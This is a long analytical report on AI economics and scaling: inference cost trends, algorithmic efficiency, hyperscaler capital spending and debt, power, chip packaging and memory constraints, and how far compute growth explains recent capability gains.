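### What users pay

Better algorithms also make finished models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price at the time. Unlike a price per token, this cost includes the effect of longer answers. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The table shows how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

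| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3x | 2.4–11.5x |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3–25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7x | 0.7–32x |

The main result, that the cost falls 5x to 10x a year, is fairly solid for science and mathematics, but for software engineering the interval includes a rise in cost.

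Prices can also fall because chips improve or competition lowers sellers' margins. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which should sell for close to what they cost to run because any provider can offer them. Among these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6x a year on both the science and mathematics benchmarks. They divided this by 1.4x to account for cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining 3x or so to algorithms.

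In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that inference efficiency improves 3x to 10x a year. They also explain that it matters why prices fall, because price cuts from competition end once margins are thin, while technical progress can continue.

The agreement with the older 3x figure may be a coincidence, because that figure measures the saving in compute for training a model, while the newer one measures the saving in the cost of running it. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, for example by training a small model for longer than usual. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both figures, along with a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

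The cost of running the best available model on the three benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year, even as the cost of matching older performance fell. New records took larger models and longer answers, which outweighed the lower price per token. If these rates hold, a year from now the record-holder will cost 15 to 180 times as much to run as a model that only matches today's best. This supports Ord's suspicion that the cost of the best performance is rising, although each trend comes from only five to seven record-setting models.

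Users may therefore see little change in what they pay for a task if they keep switching to better models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tries to measure the quality-adjusted price per completed task by multiplying each model's listed price by the output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Its pooled index rises 36% a year (0.31 in natural logarithms), but the interval extends from a fall of almost half to a more than fourfold rise. The paper concludes that its data don't show whether the price is rising or falling.

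The main problem is that the paper applies token counts from July or August 2026 to every earlier month. The index also covers only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for their quality during the period, so it is weak evidence against the falling prices reported in *The Price of Progress*.

Spending data are more recent but don't measure the price of a task either. Figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, show that US businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March (Fortune, 2026). Frontier models' share of usage also fell, from 53% in early August to 45%, so part of the decline probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models.

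### Growth on a constant budget

Algorithmic progress provides a reply to Ord's argument that adding compute can drive progress for only a limited time. Even if developers stopped increasing their spending on training, they could buy about 1.4x as much compute each year because chips keep improving. If algorithms also became 3x more efficient, effective compute would grow 4.2x a year and rise tenfold in

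ln 10 ÷ ln(3 × 1.4) = 1.6 years

The next table shows the same calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. Its last column is based on Ord's estimate that each GPT generation used 70 times the training compute of the one before.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Time for a tenfold rise | Time for a 70-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4x | 6.8 years | 12.6 years |
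| 2x | 2.8x | 2.2 years | 4.1 years |
| 3x | 4.2x | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 6x | 8.4x | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 10x | 14x | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |

With a 3x algorithmic gain, developers on a flat budget would get the equivalent of a GPT generation's increase in compute every three years, compared with more than twelve years without it. The reply is strong because this progress wouldn't require exponential growth in money or electricity. But researchers measured the 3x gain while spending on AI was growing very fast, and the gain may not continue without that growth.

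### Gains that appear only at scale

Some methods save more compute the larger the model is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this by comparing Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

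Most other improvements were small and didn't grow with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual components from a small Transformer, most changed the compute needed by less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gives 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023 but far below that year's largest training runs. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, balancing model size and data better (the change from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's) by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 3,400x, compared with the 22,000x that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. The first two reductions depend on scale and account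 for 88% of the reconstructed gain in logarithmic terms.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline method. If a developer keeps using the same modern Transformer, with a mixture-of-experts design, while its compute grows 4.1x a year, its algorithmic efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, even though its algorithm has not changed. Its gain over a Transformer without the experts stays at 2x, so by that measure the growth rate is zero. If compute grew only 1.4x a year, as on a constant budget, the same relationship between compute and efficiency would reduce the 63% to about 12%.

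Only part of the measured algorithmic progress would disappear if compute stopped growing quickly. Transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the compute levels of 2017, the year they were introduced. A comparable invention would immediately help a developer with a flat compute budget, but such inventions are rare and hard to predict.

The figures for 2023 are also uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. The experiments didn't test better training data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

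### The compute needed for research

Limited compute can also prevent developers from discovering better methods, because small tests can be misleading, as with the 4-bit training recipes. A researcher with few chips may drop a method that helps only in larger models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is above 1, a company can keep increasing its research output by adding researchers, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output no matter how many researchers the company adds. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, a company that starts with one unit of each could never more than double its output by adding researchers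 alone. With an elasticity of zero, adding researchers wouldn't increase its output at all.

One study examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If research depends on the total amount of compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace compute. If research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean researchers can barely replace compute. These experiments become more expensive as frontier models grow, even though each FLOP gets cheaper.

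The data aren't enough to determine which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data can't be used to detect companies running more or fewer of them. Two papers from autumn 2026 still treat the matter as open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and for training among the possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves both out of its model.

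The effect of a flat research budget depends on which model is right. If total research compute matters, its slower growth would slow the search for better methods unless companies hired more people. If near-frontier experiments matter, a flat budget might do less harm, because final training runs would also grow more slowly and companies could afford as many near-frontier experiments as before. In both models, however, the same research effort brings smaller percentage gains over time if good ideas become harder to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider more plausible than the reverse. An annual gain of 3x is therefore more likely to shrink than to persist once research budgets stop growing.

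Better data could keep the gain higher. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models and spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. According to the Epoch AI essay, better data is a more plausible explanation for recent progress than scale-dependent methods, because models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But generating data also takes compute. The usual estimates leave out the compute a larger model used to produce a smaller one's training text, so some of the measured efficiency gain comes from compute that wasn't counted.

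## How long money, power and manufacturing can keep growing

Research budgets and the rest of the AI build-out can grow only while companies can find money for chips, electricity to run them and factories to make their parts.

### What the cloud companies spend

Five US companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Their capital expenditure (capex) is therefore a good guide to how much money is going into AI computing. The first four spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, after reporting their first-quarter results, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026.

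*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how these plans changed. In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by the end of October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. The total had slipped slightly since July because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late. Not all of the money goes to AI. Amazon's $220 billion, for example, also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

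For 2027, the companies have so far said only that spending will rise a lot. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. Those figures would mean growth of about 1.4x and 1.8x. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. That plan is the least certain of these figures, since SpaceX would have to triple its spending in a year.

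### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Until 2026 these companies could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the five companies' capex had grown about 70% a year since the second quarter of 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting point of the cash-flow trend moved that date by about a quarter in either direction.

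The five companies' spending overtook their cash flow on schedule. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion, according to the Reuters analysis *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Spending had never exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) reports third-quarter spending of $230 billion and cash flow of $199 billion. It is a weak source that relays Binance Research figures, but they are consistent with Reuters'. Together, the two sets of figures imply a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half of the year.

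Capex doubled from a year earlier and operating cash flow rose 29%, both faster than Epoch AI's trends. Capex took up 103% of operating cash flow over the first nine months. In May, the bank Jefferies had expected it to take up 92% for the full year, up from 41% in 2023, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

The trends did less well for individual companies. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so it turns negative at the crossing.

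| Company | Capex planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta well before their trends implied it would. Alphabet had some unusual costs, including a $5.2 billion EU fine and a growing inventory of TPUs for sale to other companies. But its free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine, and was already negative in the second quarter.

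A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's useful life. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in a quarter when its free cash flow was negative $33.5 billion.

### Borrowing

The companies first saved money by buying back fewer of their own shares. Buybacks fell 83%, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period a year later, and Alphabet and Meta stopped them. The companies have little left to cut except dividends, which came to $37 billion, so they have to fund any further spending growth beyond cash flow from reserves, debt or new shares.

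The companies have already started to raise large sums. In the third quarter Amazon issued $48.1 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). In one week around the start of November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). By mid-October companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds, 90% more than in all of 2025, by Binance Research's count.

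Lenders treat borrowers very differently, and Microsoft has had an easier time than Meta. *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026), from the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that investors placed about $115 billion of orders for a $25 billion Microsoft bond. The rating agency S&P kept Meta's credit rating at AA− but changed the outlook to negative, because it expects Meta's spending to exceed its cash flow by $71 billion in 2027. Meta disputes this. Meta also announced a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling ordinary and preferred shares, and Nvidia and AMD said they would buy a combined $4 billion of the shares. When chipmakers finance their customers in this way, some of the demand for chips depends on the chipmakers' money.

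Capex also leaves out some of what the companies owe. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them once they open. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its capex for the year, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These contracts cover equipment, inventory and energy over many years. They make growth in the next year or two more likely, but a fall in demand would cost the companies much more.

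Epoch AI concluded from an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in its *AI data centers*, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. Repaying the money is a harder problem than raising it.

### AI revenue as the source of repayment

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, and Google Cloud grew 103% to $30.7 billion. Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of $157 billion at an annual rate.

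This can be set against the yearly cost of the equipment. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and network equipment, which it writes off over six years, and the rest into data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies divided $740 billion this way and their buildings lasted 20 years, the 2026 investment would cost

(0.65 × $740 billion ÷ 6) + (0.35 × $740 billion ÷ 20) = $93 billion a year.

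The growth in cloud revenue covers that yearly cost, but the companies also have to pay for electricity, staff and interest, and some of the new revenue has nothing to do with AI. Whether revenue growth covers the cost depends most on how long the servers remain useful. If they lasted only three years, the yearly cost would rise to $173 billion, more than the growth in revenue.

Rental prices are some evidence that chips stay useful for longer. Compute now rents for more per H100e than it did in 2024, which would be surprising if better chips were quickly making older ones worthless. But a shortage can keep rental prices high even as chips become obsolete, and prices could fall quickly once the shortage ends.

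Some of the revenue is also less secure than it looks. If OpenAI and Anthropic bought all their compute from these three cloud companies, they would provide about a fifth of the companies' revenue. Both developers have paid part of their bills with money from investors, including Amazon in Anthropic's case, but eventually that money will have to come from their own customers.

Meta and Google face a different problem with AI products they don't rent out. Google's management has acknowledged that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Meta says its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run and will become profitable only if it becomes more than ten times as efficient, which Meta expects within a year.

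### When spending would reach 5% and 10% of US output

In the first quarter of 2026, US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks amounted to 1.4% of gross domestic product, double its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI. If this spending grows 1.7x a year and the economy grows 5% a year before inflation is taken out, the time to reach a given share is

years = ln(share ÷ 1.4%) ÷ ln(1.7 ÷ 1.05)

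That gives 2.6 years for a share of 5% and 4.1 years for 10%. The next table adds two other growth rates: the doubling of capex in 2026 and the 29% growth in the companies' operating cash flow.

| Growth of spending per year | 5% of US output | 10% of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | early 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 1.7x | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |
| 1.29x | spring 2032 | autumn 2035 |

US output is roughly $32 trillion, so by the dates in the middle row the spending would be about $1.8 trillion and $3.9 trillion a year. The five companies' operating cash flow was running at about $720 billion a year in 2026. If it keeps growing 29% a year, it will reach $1.3 trillion by autumn 2028 and $1.9 trillion by early 2030. Lenders, investors or other companies would have to supply the remaining $0.5 trillion a year in the first case and $2 trillion in the second.

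A share of 5% therefore looks possible. The gap would be close to the rate at which companies issued AI-related bonds in 2026. But investors would have to buy that much new debt every year, and the cloud companies would have to spend nearly all their cash on data centers.

A share of 10% would require investors to lend $2 trillion a year to an industry whose own cash flow covered half of its spending. They would do so only if AI were already earning trillions of dollars or clearly about to. By then, AI would probably have to be doing a substantial part of the economy's work. Epoch AI similarly argued, based on the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, that continued scaling after the next few years would require "an economic transformation".

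### Power

A data center needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and sometimes more. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a 700-watt H100 needs 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of the servers, network, cooling and power distribution.

Better chips reduce the power needed for each unit of computation. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34x a year, almost entirely because of the chips. At that rate, power has to grow about 1.9x a year if capacity grows 2.5x.

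That pace can't last until 2031. The world's stock will probably be near 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. Each H100e needs about 1.2 kilowatts, counting power for the whole site, so the stock would need 60 gigawatts. Four more years of growth would raise that to more than 700 gigawatts. If the United States kept its 72% share, its AI data centers would need over 500 gigawatts, more than the average of 477 gigawatts that all US power plants produced in 2023. Data centers rarely draw their full rated power. But even at 60%, the average that the Virginia utility Dominion has reported for its data centers, US AI data centers would use two-thirds as much electricity as the whole country did in 2023.

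The more immediate problem is supplying enough power to a single site. The power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 2, which currently has the most computing capacity, needs about 1.2 gigawatts before cooling, assuming its 1.5 million H100e draw 830 watts per H100e, as GB200s do. Aluminum smelters are among the most power-intensive factories, and the largest need about a gigawatt.

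Developers can build data centers faster than utilities can supply them with power. Epoch AI found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less, whereas the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years. A company that relies on the grid therefore has to wait for new capacity. Buying power from an existing plant doesn't always avoid the wait, because much of that power is already under long-term contract and other grid users may object. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

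Developers can instead build new power plants on site. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs, and that companies could expand gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. That is expensive, but a developer with tens of billions of dollars of chips would lose more by leaving them idle. Power is therefore more likely to delay sites over the next few years than to stop them. An Epoch AI essay of December 2025 similarly argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

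Delays can still be long. OpenAI's Stargate project is supposed to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. In April 2026 it had 0.3 gigawatts operating in Texas and six more US sites under construction.

### Packaging and memory

An AI chip combines three components that are hard to make. The processor comes from a logic wafer, a silicon disc on which a manufacturer, usually TSMC, prints the circuits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two, and nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS.

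Epoch AI estimates the world supply of each. The annual totals below add up its quarterly figures for wafers and use the midpoints of its ranges for packaging.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5x |
| CoWoS packaging (wafers) | 0.31 million | 0.65 million | 2.1x |
| High-bandwidth memory | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9x |

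Logic wafers grew the slowest, yet Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks in 2025. This is probably because phones and computers also use advanced wafers, so AI companies can get more by outbidding other buyers. CoWoS packaging lines and HBM memory already mostly serve AI, so there are few other buyers to outbid, and increasing supply requires new factories.

Packaging capacity is growing more slowly each year. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, and industry analysts expected about 100,000 by the end of 2026. Yearly growth therefore falls from 2.6x to 1.9x to 1.4x. Averaged over the year, packaging capacity in 2026 would be 1.6x that of 2025. For deliveries in H100e to grow 2.5x, each packaged wafer would also have to carry about 1.6x as much computing power. The switch from Blackwell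 to Rubin can provide that increase, since a Rubin counts for 3.5 times as many H100e as a GB300, but the industry can make the switch only once. After that, packaging will have to expand faster or computing capacity will grow more slowly.

Memory supply is harder to judge because Epoch AI measures it in dollars, so a rise in price looks the same as a rise in quantity. Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. Three companies supply most of it, and Jefferies thinks shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices.

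Higher memory prices alone would do limited damage to Nvidia's customers. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, half of it for memory, and sells for more than $30,000. If the price of memory doubled and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, the chip would cost buyers about a tenth more. Google and Amazon pay prices closer to the cost of production, so their prices would rise by a larger percentage. A shortage is worse for everyone, because without enough memory some chips can't be made at any price. Shortages continued into the autumn of 2026, when Intel said that a lack of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

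### A forecast from 2024

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing 4x a year for the rest of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2. Whether anyone would pay for such a run was a separate matter that Epoch AI mostly left aside. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

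| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with an installed capacity of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

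To estimate the power supply, Epoch AI assumed that total US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 to 90 gigawatts. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would get 8 gigawatts. This left little margin, so Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first and chips second.

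Data was the most uncertain constraint. Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words and expected it to grow by 50% by 2030, with images, video and audio perhaps tripling the total training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that best fits Hoffmann's data, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, about 60 times as many as GPT-4 used. That is in the lower part of the range, where the estimate depends on how much of the web is good enough to use and how many times a model can usefully train on the same text.

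Latency limits training speed even when developers add more chips. A model has to process one batch of data and update its parameters before it starts on the next, and each step takes a minimum amount of time as signals pass through the layers and between chips. Developers can use larger batches to take fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to what the model learns. Larger models also have more layers, so each step takes longer. Epoch AI found that latency would prevent only training runs above 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 15 times the size of the run it was considering.

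### How the forecast looks in late 2026

When last measured, training runs were on track to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Training compute grew about 4x a year between GPT-4, which used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 in July 2025. Growth of 3x a year after that would be enough to reach the 2030 figure. Whether the closed models of 2026 have stayed on this path is unknown.

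Epoch AI's forecast for power was far too low. The roughly 32 million H100e delivered by mid-2026 need about 38 gigawatts, of which 28 would be in the United States if it has its usual share. Some of those chips are still waiting to be installed, so US AI data centers will probably pass 30 gigawatts, the level forecast for 2030, around the end of 2026. Epoch AI called its method conservative because it relied on what utilities were then planning, and those plans did not account for how much AI companies would pay.

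The predicted order of the constraints has also been wrong so far, because packaging and memory limited production in 2025. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that both were already limiting chip production, but expected planned factories to solve the problem. Its chip forecast for 2030 still looks cautious. It assumed that one developer could use between 10% and 40% of the supply. At a share of 25%, its central figure of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run implies a world stock of roughly 400 million. Reaching that by the end of 2030, from 50 million at the end of 2026, would require growth of only 1.7x a year.

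The main conclusion has therefore held up well. Colossus 2 could perform almost 3 × 10^28 8-bit operations in nine months at 40% utilization, and a site about seven times as large could perform 2 × 10^29. To reach that size by the spring of 2030, the largest site has to grow 1.8x a year, much more slowly than it has since 2024.

### Extrapolating the largest machine

Pilz and colleagues made a simpler forecast in 2025 by extending the trends in their data. They projected that in June 2030 the leading AI supercomputer would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but that power would be the main constraint because no industrial facility had ever used that much.

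The next table extends their growth rates from the original Colossus to November 2026 and compares the result with Colossus 2. The figures for Colossus 2 assume that all its chips are GB200s or GB300s and cost $40,000 each.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance (H100s) | 0.2 million | 0.9 million | 1.5 million | 20 million |
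| Chips | 200,000 | 440,000 | 590,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion (chips only) | $200 billion |
| Power | 0.3 GW | 0.95 GW | 1.2 GW (before cooling) | 9 GW |

Colossus 2 is ahead of the trend on every measure. The projected cost is also less remarkable now that Amazon alone is spending more than $200 billion in 2026. If power doubled every ten months, the largest site would grow from 1.2 to 9 gigawatts by the spring of 2029. But Epoch AI expects a pause after Colossus 2, which makes the projected date more realistic.

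If no single site gets that much power, developers can divide a run among several. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### Will the build-out continue?

People who expect the build-out to continue can point out that forecasters have often underestimated it. Wall Street's forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

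Their best evidence, however, is demand. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud are large businesses, and all three are growing faster than they were earlier in the year or a year ago. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers take up new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. He expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and told investors, "We can fund this plan." Jassy has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft's customers have also signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73% more than a year earlier. Growing demand for tokens also suggests that the compute shortage won't end soon.

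The case that growth would stall used to rest on a revenue comparison that is now out of date. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion of annual revenue to justify its infrastructure but was earning $50 billion to $100 billion. The three cloud businesses have added more than $150 billion of annual revenue in the past year, although only part of it comes from AI. The required revenue has also risen, because capital spending has increased.

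A better argument is that spending can't keep doubling while cash flow grows 29% a year. Investors have begun to react to this gap. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled in the third quarter, but its shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall ever, after it reported negative free cash flow and weaker advertising revenue than analysts had expected. Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence*, reports a similar warning from the research firm GlobalData that the returns are uncertain. Large projects also take longer to plan and build, so investors have to commit more money further ahead of any revenue. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute for this reason.

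The optimistic financial forecasts also imply slower growth in capex. S&P expects six large companies, the five above and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. They can recover only if capex grows more slowly than operating cash flow for at least a year or two. If capex kept growing 1.7x a year, operating cash flow would have to grow even faster, but it has been growing less than half as fast as capex.

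Spending will therefore probably keep rising quickly in 2027, for which the companies have already made large commitments, and slow down around 2028 unless AI revenue accelerates sharply. After a slowdown, if chip spending grew only as fast as cash flow has in 2026 and price-performance improved 1.3x to 1.5x a year, new capacity would still grow 1.7x to 1.9x a year. If spending stopped growing, the same improvement in price-performance would still raise new capacity 1.3x to 1.5x a year.

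## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Epoch AI estimates that growth in new AI computing capacity has already slowed, from roughly 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024, but AI models did not start improving more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year from then until the end of 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 1, 2026, puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

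The next table compares the growth of the world's stock of AI chips with the rise in the record score.

| Period | Growth of the stock | Rise in the best ECI score (points) | Points per doubling of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.6x | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 4.3x | 16.5 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 3.0x | 12.4 | 7.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.6x | 7.4 | 11.5 |

The yearly figures are sensitive to release dates. OpenAI released o1 two weeks before the end of 2024, and if it had waited until January, the table would show 10.5 points for 2024 and 18.4 for 2025. Even so, each doubling of the stock has clearly come with more progress since 2024 than in 2023.

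### Four explanations

One possible reason is the delay between chip deliveries and better models, but it would have to last more than two years. Chips take about three months to install, a large training run takes several more, and the developer then has to refine and test the model. The 2023 surge in deliveries would therefore have produced better models mainly in 2024 and 2025, which fits the acceleration. But deliveries slowed mostly between 2023 and 2024, so with the same delay progress should have slowed from 2025 on, and models were still improving at about the same pace in mid-2026.

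Frontier developers also took a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew around 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, so the company behind most of the progress was barely affected by the worldwide slowdown. This is a good explanation of why progress didn't slow, but not of why it nearly doubled in speed.

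Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer answers fit the acceleration better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures (the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

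The fourth measure, which uses a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their RL on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. This pattern suggests that RL caused the acceleration, but the evidence is weak because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change.

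The estimated date of the change of pace is slightly too early for this explanation. Epoch AI's best estimate is April 8, 2024, and its 90% interval ends on August 19, about three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The early date may result from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. If scores jumped suddenly in September, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach them.

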